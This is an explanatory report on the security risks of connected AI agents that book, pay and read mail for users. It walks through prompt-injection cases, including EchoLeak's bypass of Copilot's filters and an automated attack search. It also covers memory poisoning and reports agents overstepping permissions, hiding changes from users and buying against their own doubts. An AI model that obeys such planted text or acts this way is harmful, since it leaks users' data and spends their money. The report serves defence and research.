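# Security risks of connected AI agents that act on a user's behalf

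## What are connected AI agents, and what may they now do for a user?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions over several steps toward a goal that someone set. An agent can send an email, fill in a form or pay a bill itself, while a chatbot returns text and leaves the user to act on it. A connected agent is linked to its user's accounts, to outside services or to other agents. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Meta both offer consumers connected agents that keep working while their users do something else.

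Security researchers study connected agents because outsiders can reach an agent through the same connections it uses to act for its user. An agent that reads its user's inbox also reads messages from strangers, and an outsider who manages to steer the agent can use everything it has access to. Connected agents also raise commercial and legal questions, such as how a shop can tell whose agent it is serving and who bears the loss when the agent buys the wrong thing.

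### From a goal to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search the web, open a page, send an email or make a payment. The model receives the goal and a description of each tool, then writes a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model picks the next step. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, an early system for operating a browser, repeated this cycle, clicking, scrolling and typing until the model judged the task complete or needed something from the user.

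Suppose a user tells an agent to book a trip to Lisbon for under 600 euros. The agent checks the user's calendar and finds the weekend of 12 to 15 March free. It searches for flights and chooses a return fare of 190 euros. That leaves 410 euros for three nights, and it finds a hotel room at 120 euros a night. The booking page adds 12 euros of city tax, which brings the total to 562 euros, so the agent continues. If the total had passed 600, it would have looked for something cheaper. The model chooses these steps as results come in, rather than following a sequence written in advance. This lets an agent use a website its developer never saw, but it also means nobody can predict exactly what the agent will do there.

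The model bases each of these choices on much more than the user's one sentence. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyzes OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. At every step, OpenClaw gives the model a text that combines standing instructions, the list of tools, files from the agent's workspace, outside content and the results of earlier tool calls. Some of this material is kept from one task to the next. This is called the agent's memory, and it holds things such as the history of past sessions, saved files, and settings about the agent's identity and its user's habits. For the Lisbon trip, memory might include the user's home airport and dislike of early flights.

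An agent reaches the user's calendar and inbox through connectors, which are standing links that give it access to an account or service. To set one up in ChatGPT, the user picks an account, reviews the permissions that the app requests and approves the link, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. An agent can still access an inbox in June that the user connected in December to plan a holiday, unless the user has disconnected it. Some connectors can also trigger tasks. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* describes tasks that run automatically whenever a new Gmail or Slack message arrives, so the sender, who may be anyone, determines when the agent starts.

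### What one trip to Lisbon touches

An agent that books the whole trip deals with most of the following.

| Account, page or service | What the agent reads there | What it can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or text messages with the user | The request, corrections, approvals | Ask questions, report back |
| Its own memory | Home airport, past trips, preferences | Store new facts |
| Calendar | Free dates, other people's invitations | Add or move events |
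| Email account | Old bookings, newsletters, mail from strangers | Send, forward or delete mail |
| Search engine and comparison sites | Results, prices, advertisements | Follow links |
| Airline's website | Fares, baggage rules | Enter passport details, book a seat |
| Hotel-booking site | Descriptions, guest reviews, cancellation terms | Reserve a room, message the hotel |
| Password manager | Which saved logins exist | Fill in a login |
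| Payment wallet | Available cards, the total | Start a payment |
| The hotel's own booking agent, if it has one | Offers and replies | Negotiate, accept terms |

These contacts make up much of the agent's attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or extract something from it. A guest review is one such point, since any guest can write one. The ability to forward mail is another, because it can be used to send out private information. Xu and Chen order the parts of an agent by the route an attack would take through them: hostile text enters with what the model reads, leads to an action through a tool, may be stored in memory and can then spread through the agent's links to other systems.

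An agent can reach some of these services through their web pages, as a person does. For others it uses a protocol, an agreed format for messages between machines. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in "agentic commerce" (buying and selling by agents), lists seven protocols and standards for commerce and payments alone. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to outside tools, data sources and services. A2A, or Agent2Agent, connects agents to other agents, such as the hotel's. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, connects agents to payment systems using signed records of what the user authorised.

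### How much the user hands over

Delegation is a user's grant of authority to an agent, including the limits on that authority. The booking request "Lisbon, under 600 euros" sets two limits and leaves many others unstated. The user probably does not want a dormitory bed, and surely does not expect the agent to cancel Monday's meetings because the Tuesday flight is cheaper.

Developers can test how well an agent fills such gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for one of the company's strongest models, has an appendix on Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched on that model. In one experiment, a dot worked through a chain of tasks in the same environment. Its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so explicitly, and it had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. With five tasks between the first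 and the last, OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, the share rose to 19.7%. OpenAI found no severe breaches in these runs, but an agent that works for the same user for months will face much longer chains.

Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy in financial operations, and the Lisbon trip can sit at any of them.

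At Level 0, called advisory, the agent analyses and recommends while people take every action. For example, it would send its user two flights and a hotel with prices, and the user would do the booking.

At Level 1 (supervised), the agent proposes transactions and, within strict limits, carries out types that a person has approved in advance. People decide on the exceptions. For example, if the user has approved economy fares under 200 euros on two airlines, the agent buys a 190-euro economy ticket on one of them but asks before booking a hotel.

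At Level 2, delegated, the agent can make a broad range of transactions within policy constraints, and people review them periodically. For example, the agent can pay for both a flight and a hotel before the user looks at either, and the user can check the receipts at the end of the week.

At Level 3 (fully autonomous), people set only high-level goals and constraints. The user has said something like "plan us a few short breaks a year, for 2,500 euros at most", and the agent chose Lisbon itself.

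The survey concentrates on the upper two levels. Its definition of an autonomous financial agent excludes systems that need a person to confirm each transaction, which Mao and colleagues call co-pilots. This distinction is useful for classifying commercial products, because the same product can be a co-pilot for one task and an autonomous agent for another.

### Dots

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, takes on recurring work, follows up by ChatGPT, text message, email and Slack, and often passes parts of a job to subagents, which are agents that work under it. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a new dot had only its own virtual computer at first and asked for permission as tasks required more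 tools. The requests felt natural to Voorhees and made it comfortable to keep expanding what the dot could do. A new dot also draws on what ChatGPT already has in memory about its user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

At launch, a personal dot required a $100-a-month subscription. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It also reports that since November OpenAI has routed some of the work to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. The September test results are for Astra, so they may not hold for every task a dot now does.

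A dot does much of its work without being asked. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. In the second case, the dot checks the shop's price-match policy by itself and starts the refund request once the user approves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a trial in which the journalist Casey Newton used a dot for office work. The dot declined a radio show's request that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions.

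A dot cannot buy anything without the user's approval. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States can have a dot check out through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and passes a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet then gives the dot a payment token in place of the card number. For the Lisbon trip, the user would have to approve two purchases, one from the airline and one from the hotel. A dot that shops is therefore a co-pilot in the survey's sense, even if it spent the previous week comparing fares on its own. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company aims to give agents more control over time.

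The user approves the use of a saved website login only once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). That approval covers everything the dot later does on the site except paying through the wallet, unless another rule stops it.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users can write Custom Rules for their dot and that a separate check runs before it acts. A dot's confirmation policy also restricts dealings with agents outside OpenAI's system unless the user explicitly asks for them, so a dot should not start negotiating with a hotel's agent on its own.

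OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps. The strictest, "Always ask", requires approval even for reading. The second lets ChatGPT read without asking, and the third also lets it take low-risk actions without asking. The fourth, "Allow all actions", removes the remaining prompts for whatever the app supports. OpenAI labels this setting as an elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may appear for a single app or account. Actions that may call for extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing who can see a document and buying something.

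It is hard to say how many people have a dot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion people a week, but this counts all ChatGPT users, and most of what they do there involves no dot. Since 18 November, Dots have been on by default in eligible Enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opts out, and this change may matter more than any count of users.

### Muse, browser agents and OpenClaw

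Meta's Muse is the main consumer rival. It is free where Meta offers it and, according to Keverenge, can watch eBay listings and flag overlooked emails, among other tasks. In late September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted it heavily as a new peer to Instagram and WhatsApp, according to Newsroom America. Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which gives the company an interest in its agents completing purchases.

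Browser agents came before both. They work mainly through a web browser, so they don't need a connector for each site and can in principle use any page that a person can open. The Computer-Using Agent asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as entering login details. Its successor came in July 2025 and had its own computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to plan and buy the ingredients of a Japanese breakfast for four. The agent still prompted the user to log in. OpenAI now marks that announcement as outdated. The browser has become one of many tools inside a dot, and users who had to type their passwords less than two years ago can now let the dot fill in a saved login.

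OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot, is open-source software that people can install and extend themselves, with no comparable company between the agent and its user. Xu and Chen describe tools for handling files, controlling a browser, sending messages and operating devices, along with "skills", add-on packages that let the agent do new jobs. Timed triggers let it start work without a message from its owner.

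Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw as a framework for fully autonomous agents with digital wallets on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The model either controls the wallet's private keys, the secret codes that authorise a transfer, or has been given the power to sign with them. Unless the owner requires someone to confirm payments, an OpenClaw agent could pay for the flight and the room in Lisbon before the owner has seen either price.

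## Why does each added freedom give attackers more to work with?

Connected agents are open to attack even when carefully programmed, because a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from text that somebody else wrote, and the agent acts with its user's authority.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the Lisbon booking, that sequence includes the user's request, the hotel's description and reviews by past guests. The user means the request as an instruction and the reviews as information, but both reach the model in the same form. If a review contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may act on it. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers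 call this indirect prompt injection.

Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a command into a form field, such as a name box, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance and passing the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix because they have no internal division between instructions and data. Developers can mark outside text as data and train the model to give it less weight, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that text.

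Defenses can make a successful attack very unlikely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of the company's models in an evaluation with an automated check running. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can keep inventing new ones.

### The confused deputy

Injected text matters more when the program that reads it has powers the attacker lacks. The programmer Norm Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into a form a computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission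 to write to files there.

The same directory held the company's billing records. A user entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler had permission, so it overwrote the records.

Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but found no rule that worked. Users sometimes had good reason to send output to another directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. The compiler had authority from both its user and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Since the user had no capability for the billing records, the trick would fail.

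An agent can become a confused deputy too. The guest who writes a hotel review cannot read the user's email, but the agent that reads the review can. However, an agent is harder to protect than the compiler was. The compiler was still doing the task it was asked to do when it wrote debugging output to the wrong file. An injected instruction can give an agent a new task, such as searching the inbox for passport scans, and the agent can combine several tools to carry it out. The attacker also doesn't need to be able to start the agent, whereas the Tymshare user had to run the compiler.

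Hardy's solution is also harder to apply to agents. A programmer can find the line of code that writes the debugging output and attach the user's authority to it. In an agent, the model decides what to do from everything it has read, so there is no such line. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Narrow permissions can still limit what a confused agent can reach, but they do not show whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

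### What an attacker needs to steal data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together can let an agent leak its user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Connecting an agent to an inbox can be enough to meet all three, since the agent can then read private mail, receive mail from strangers and forward messages.

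This kind of theft requires all three conditions. An agent without private data has nothing to leak, and an attacker can't instruct an agent that never reads untrusted content. If the agent can't send data out, it may find the passport scan, but the attacker never receives it.

In practice, it is hard to stop an agent from sending data out, because opening a web address or loading an image can also carry information to whoever runs the site. In later posts collected as *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by having it follow links that spelled them out one letter at a time. Anthropic has since closed that route.

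Other kinds of harm do not need all three conditions. Injected text can lead an agent to delete the user's calendar without any data leaving the account. It can also lead to a fraudulent purchase that sends the attacker money, even if the agent has read nothing private. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing requests, does not rule out these harms. According to the company's description, which Willison quotes, injected text can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour.

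Attackers may find it easier to trick an agent into paying than into giving up secrets. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as shopping or booking a rental. The agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a digital wallet. A safeguard that only protected secrets would have missed most of these failures. Many of the sites did not need to inject instructions, because paying was already part of the user's task.

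Willison's conditions are therefore a good test for data theft but too narrow to show whether an agent is safe. More generally, an attacker needs some influence over what the agent reads and a tool whose misuse would hurt the user. In data theft, those tools are the ones that read data and send it. Agents can also do damage by accident, without an attacker, which Willison treats as a separate problem.

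### The Lisbon trip at four levels of autonomy

The table below applies Mao and colleagues' four levels of autonomy to the Lisbon trip. Each row shows what changes from the row above, starting from a user who does everything personally.

| Level | Freedom added | Human check removed | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | The agent searches and draws up a shortlist | The user no longer looks through the search results | A fake hotel can reach the shortlist with the agent's recommendation |
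| 1, supervised | The agent buys economy fares under 200 euros from two approved airlines | The user no longer sees the date, route and price before payment | The agent can waste almost 200 euros on a useless ticket, though the money goes to a real airline |
| 2, delegated | The agent chooses the sellers and pays for both flight and hotel | The user no longer sees who is getting the money until the weekly look at receipts | After a 190-euro flight, up to 410 euros can go to a hotel that does not exist, and the user may take a week to notice |
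| 3, fully autonomous | The agent decides when and where to travel, within 2,500 euros a year | The user no longer makes a specific request to compare with the receipts | A fake offer can set off a trip that nobody planned, and the whole yearly budget is within reach |

A thief gains most from the step between Level 1 and Level 2, because from Level 2 on the money can go to the attacker. The agent's instructions are also vaguest at Level 3. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence an agent, even with safeguards in place.

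These levels describe control over money, so they are a poor guide to the risk of data theft. An agent that only recommends hotels can still meet all of Willison's conditions if it reads the user's inbox and opens web pages.

Many people seem reluctant to let an agent pay without their approval. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. The paper also tested whether sixteen models would stop where people wanted them to. The models committed to purchases even when the product was a poor fit, and even when their own output had flagged that the evidence did not justify buying.

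### Freedoms that last beyond one task

Standing access to an account can expose a user's old data to an attacker. If a user connects an inbox for help with one holiday, a hostile message can lead the agent to years of old mail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the general point in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the possible damage grows with the trust and permissions a user has granted.

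Open browser sessions give an agent still more access. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, so a person has to copy a bank account number to move it between tabs. An agent that can read several tabs may carry the data across by itself. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven browsers with built-in agents and found that the agents differed in how much they interacted with the barrier between sites.

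A deceived agent that can freely use a saved card can pay without checking with its user. Without a saved card, it must ask the user for a card number, which gives the user a chance to notice that the hotel looks wrong. Dots also give the user that chance by asking them to approve each wallet payment.

Memory lets one successful attack affect later tasks. Suppose a hostile page leads the agent to falsely record that its user prefers a certain booking site. The agent may use that site to book a trip months later, after the page has disappeared. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes this as turning a temporary weakness into a permanent one. The user may also struggle to trace the mistake to its cause, since nothing on the booking page looks hostile.

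An agent that starts work on every incoming email gives attackers another attempt with each message they send. If each hostile message has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Real attempts are often similar and so tend to fail together, which would lower the figure. Still, the calculation helps explain why Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in security.

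An agent's speed leaves the user little time to step in. In the 492 runs where an agent fell for a scam, Wu and colleagues found a median of two actions between the first appearance of the main warning sign and the final step, such as the payment. The agent opened a page with reviews, terms, contact details or information about the seller in only 13 of those runs. A user notified a minute after the payment can dispute it but is too late to prevent it.

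### Are people any harder to deceive?

Giving an agent more freedom removes human checks, but some evidence suggests that those checks often offered little protection. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and, partway through each session, saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

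Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check its default, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. The company's data on ordinary use also show that users' attention depends on what they are asked to approve. They reject only 3% of single actions but 39% of plans. A request to pay 360 euros for three nights in a hotel is probably closer to a plan than to the fiftieth command of the day, so people may check it more carefully.

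Agents also do well against familiar phishing, messages that impersonate someone trustworthy to get information or money. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that roughly 9% to 20% of people fall for phishing in controlled simulations. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six agents phishing emails from public collections, and the agents caught every one.

Tan and colleagues then used each agent's responses to improve the instructions for generating new emails. Four of the six agents became much easier to deceive. Qwen3.7-Plus, for example, went from 0.12 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means complete failure. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed fairly stable. The old emails were written to deceive people, so an agent's ability to resist them is little evidence of how it will handle messages written to deceive agents.

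Two studies compared people and agents on web pages designed to push visitors into choices they did not intend, such as a preselected extra at checkout. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found that these designs worked on people in 31% of generated tasks and on agents in about 60% to 79%. In *SusBench* (2025), people avoided 67.5% of the deceptive designs and agents avoided between 62% and 68%, with no detectable overall difference. People did about equally well in both studies, so the results conflict only on agents. *DECEPTICON* used an agent's attempts to make its generated tasks harder, which may have biased them against agents, but a large gap also appeared on copies of real websites. *SusBench* had only 29 human participants, mostly young and well educated. Both studies tested models from 2025, so neither establishes how current agents compare with people.

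A better study would give people and current agents the same tasks, with real money at stake and attacks adapted to each group. It should also test people who supervise an agent, as the owner of a dot does, and measure what they lose as well as what they notice. *ScamWorld* tested newer models but had no human comparison group.

Such a study would also have to count how many attacks each group faces. Suppose an agent falls for 2% of hostile messages and its user would fall for 10%. If the agent reads ten times as many because it opens every email and follows every search result, attackers will succeed against it twice as often as against the user.

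## How can an attacker take over an agent through what it reads?

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described and named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that anyone manipulating a language model would type into it directly. Greshake's team demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4.

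### From a planted text to a stolen passport scan

The attacker first plants the text. For the Lisbon trip, this could be a hotel review that praises the breakfast and adds that booking assistants must send the guest's passport scan to a certain address. The attacker can hide this instruction from human readers. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat could follow instructions on a web page even when the person viewing the page couldn't see them.

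The second step is retrieval. The agent opens the hotel's page to compare prices, and its software adds the review to the text that the model receives. The attacker doesn't have to know who the user is or when the search will happen. To reach a particular person, the attacker can send an email instead.

The model then treats the passport request in the review as part of the booking, when it should treat it as something a stranger wrote. This mistake is easy to make because hotels often ask guests for identification.

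The model then makes its tool calls, writing one request to search the inbox for the scan and another to email it. The software carries out both with the user's access because they look just like the requests the model makes for its user.

As a result, the attacker receives the scan. If the agent also finishes the booking, the user gets a valid reservation and has little reason to look for a problem.

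The attack can fail at any of these steps. The booking site may delete the review, the agent may choose another hotel, the model may recognise the trick, or a safeguard may hold the outgoing email for approval. However, the attacker doesn't have to plan every detail, because an agent that is good at working out details for its user can do the same for an attacker. Greshake and colleagues observed that a model might pursue an attacker's goal from a general description alone.

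### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal an organisation's internal data by sending one email to an employee. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Copilot can read the emails and files the employee can read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure.

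The employee did not need to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot would retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to add an image to its answer and put confidential details in the image's web address. When the employee's program tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker.

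The attack had to overcome four obstacles.

| Obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A filter looked for injected instructions in incoming text | The attacker worded the email as a work request to the employee |
| Copilot's software removed outside links from answers | The link had a less common format, which the software did not recognise |
| The employee would have to click a link to send the data | The attacker used an image, which loads without a click |
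| Images could load only from approved sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetched the attacker's address |

Copilot could not send emails itself, so the attacker used an image in place of the email tool from the Lisbon example. The attacker also had Copilot leave the hostile email out of its answer. At most, the employee might have noticed a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before its public disclosure, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it. Only the first obstacle depended on recognising a hostile message. The others involved how links and images load, so Microsoft could close those routes even though language models still confuse instructions with data.

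### From crude commands to plausible requests

Early prompt injections could be as simple as a command to AI agents added to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how attackers changed their approach as models became better at ignoring such commands. The most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a criminal deceives a person into helping, for example by posing as a colleague.

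OpenAI gives the example of an attacker's email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company's restructuring and listed routine jobs, such as finishing role descriptions and checking budgets, along with finding an employee's name and address. Further down, the attacker asked for these details to be sent to a supposed compliance system and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to send them.

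In testing, this attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a new employee process. The request probably helped the attacker, since it made employee records relevant and included an instruction to check every source.

A filter can often catch a crude command by its form, but catching this email would require knowing whether the meeting took place and whether the compliance system was real. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

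The company also compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, and no training will enable the worker to spot every lie, so the employer caps refunds and flags suspicious messages to limit the damage. The comparison is a good argument for limiting what agents can do, but it leaves out how widely a weakness can spread. Different workers may not fall for the same lie, but thousands of agents may run on the same model, so an email that deceives one may deceive many others.

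### Tool descriptions, plugins and skills

An agent reads tool descriptions, skills and the results of tool calls alongside the user's request, and an attacker can exploit each in a different way.

Whoever publishes a tool writes its description, which the model uses to decide when and how to call the tool. Suppose the Lisbon agent has a currency converter from an unknown developer. The developer could falsely claim in the description that the converter needs the user's travel documents along with each amount. The agent would then leak the documents while converting currency, and the user might see only a tool called "Currency converter". The model may also read the description during tasks that don't involve currency, so a hostile instruction there can affect those tasks too.

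Plugins and skills are harder to screen because they often contain instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. An instruction in a hotel review is a clear sign of trouble, but a skill for booking hotels normally contains instructions, so a filter would have to judge whether each one serves the user. Xu and Chen list weak trust models for such add-ons among the main unsolved problems in agent security.

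Tool results can carry an attack even when the tool works as intended. For example, an email tool returns whatever a stranger has sent. Agents are especially exposed because they use each result to choose their next step, often many times in one task.

### How automated search finds new attacks

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find weaknesses in other agents. A lead agent ran the search with four subagents. The first wrote down why an attack should work and what observation would refute that explanation. The second designed an attack to test the explanation, and the attack then ran against an isolated copy of the target. The third compared the outcome with the prediction. Every ten rounds, the fourth checked the search for problems such as attacks that fooled the scoring system without doing real harm.

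Writing the explanation first prevented the agents from inventing one after a lucky success. The system kept an idea only after at least three confirmations, including at least one successful attack. The idea also needed a score of 0.6 or higher on this formula, where C is the number of tests that confirmed the explanation and F the number that refuted it:

(C + 1) / (C + F + 2)

An idea with six confirmations and two refutations, for example, scores 7/10 and passes.

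The search produced 117 ideas for attacking two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each running on three models from Chinese developers. The largest group, with 29 ideas, relied on false claims that someone had authorised an action. Another 23 split a harmful task into steps that looked harmless one at a time. The false claims of authority also had the highest failure rate, at 20% of conclusive tests. In general, an attack worked better when it gave the agent a problem to solve, such as a blocked step in its task, than when it merely asserted that a sender was trustworthy. This fits OpenAI's account of attackers moving from commands to plausible requests.

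In one attack, a user had asked an agent to download a file and upload it to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attacker added a false notice to a GitHub tool's response that the upload was on hold until the user's account endorsed an unrelated project. The agent, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, endorsed the project and tried the upload again.

Mao, Qian and colleagues then tested the same idea in a shop. The user asked the agent to buy two more of a T-shirt ordered last month. At checkout, the agent received a false notice that the shop was holding the order for a security check until the agent changed the account's password to one the attacker had chosen. The agent changed the password and completed the purchase. A real user would have received the T-shirts, and the attacker could have logged in to the account.

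To do this outside a test, an attacker would need a way to change what the checkout tool returns, such as control over the tool. The result also depends on the model. When MiniMax-M2.7, running in Codex, received injected requests for password changes and money transfers during the search, it either stopped to ask for consent or treated them as outside its task.

For the tests on new tasks, the researchers froze the collection of ideas and allowed one attempt per task. On average, 47% of attempts succeeded, but this figure includes tests in which the attacker was the agent's own user. In the set of tests with only indirect attacks, 25% succeeded against Claude Code and 20% against Codex.

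In some tests, attack ideas developed on one model also worked well on others. When the attacker was the user, these ideas achieved on average 88% of the success rate of ideas developed on the target model itself. Attack ideas transferred less reliably between types of work. Those developed on a set of business and medical tasks succeeded in only 7.7% of attempts on a set covering shopping, GitHub and daily life.

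### Attacks that wait in memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack through an agent's memory into three stages. For the attack to succeed, the agent must store a false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. If each stage worked in 80% of the cases that reached it, the whole attack would work about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

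The researchers used automated searches to improve the first two stages. One search produced a template that could carry different false memories in many kinds of document. Another reworded each memory to resemble questions the user was likely to ask later, because many assistants retrieve memories by their similarity to the user's question.

Models differed greatly in how often they stored false memories, the first stage of the attack. GPT-5.5 did so in up to 99.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues had designed to influence an agent's actions.

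Users may not notice when an agent stores a false memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a test on a real installation of OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4. The agent's inbox held four unread emails, one of which the attacker had disguised as a routine note from the user to themselves. The user asked the agent, through the chat service Discord, to summarise the important unread mail. The agent added the attacker's false information to its permanent profile of the user and summarised only the other three emails. Discord displayed the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so the user could not see the change there.

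Businesses have already tried to plant memories in ordinary users' AI assistants. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported that few attackers seemed to have adopted prompt injection. Three months later, Microsoft (2026) reported that 31 real businesses, in fields such as finance, health and law, had tried to influence what AI assistants remember about them. Its researchers found 50 different attempts among links from 60 days of email traffic.

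The companies used a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures do not show how many memories changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time.

With the button, an attacker also doesn't have to get the model to follow instructions in outside text, which is what makes indirect injection difficult. The hidden request reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from outside text could accept it.

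### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

An attacker can also start an agent's tasks without misleading the model. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude work in a user's open accounts. Any other extension that could run code on Claude's website could start certain Claude tasks by faking a click.

Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks with fixed prompts. One reads the user's Gmail, another the latest Google document and its comments, and a third the calendar. When someone clicks a particular button on Claude's website, the extension identifies the task and loads its prompt. Browsers mark whether a person or a script produced each click, but the extension did not check this mark, so a script could trigger a task. The company Manifold Security did this with six lines of code.

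By default, the user must still approve the task before Claude reads anything. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 when "Act without asking" is on. The attacker could choose only among the nine tasks. Manifold demonstrated that the trigger worked, but not that stolen data could reach an attacker.

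This was an ordinary software flaw because the mistake happened before the model received anything. Claude then received one of Anthropic's own prompts through the normal route, with no sign that a script had sent it. Manifold reproduced the flaw with the extension set to Opus, Sonnet and Fable, three of Anthropic's models. Its proposed fix was a single line of code that rejects fake clicks. A more careful model would not have solved the problem. Manifold classified the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but that label fits poorly because the attacker supplies no text for the model to misread.

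The forged click was the unfixed part of an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on Claude's website, including scripts that another extension had put there. An attacker could therefore send Claude any prompt. Anthropic responded in May by limiting these scripts to the nine built-in tasks, so attackers could no longer write their own prompts.

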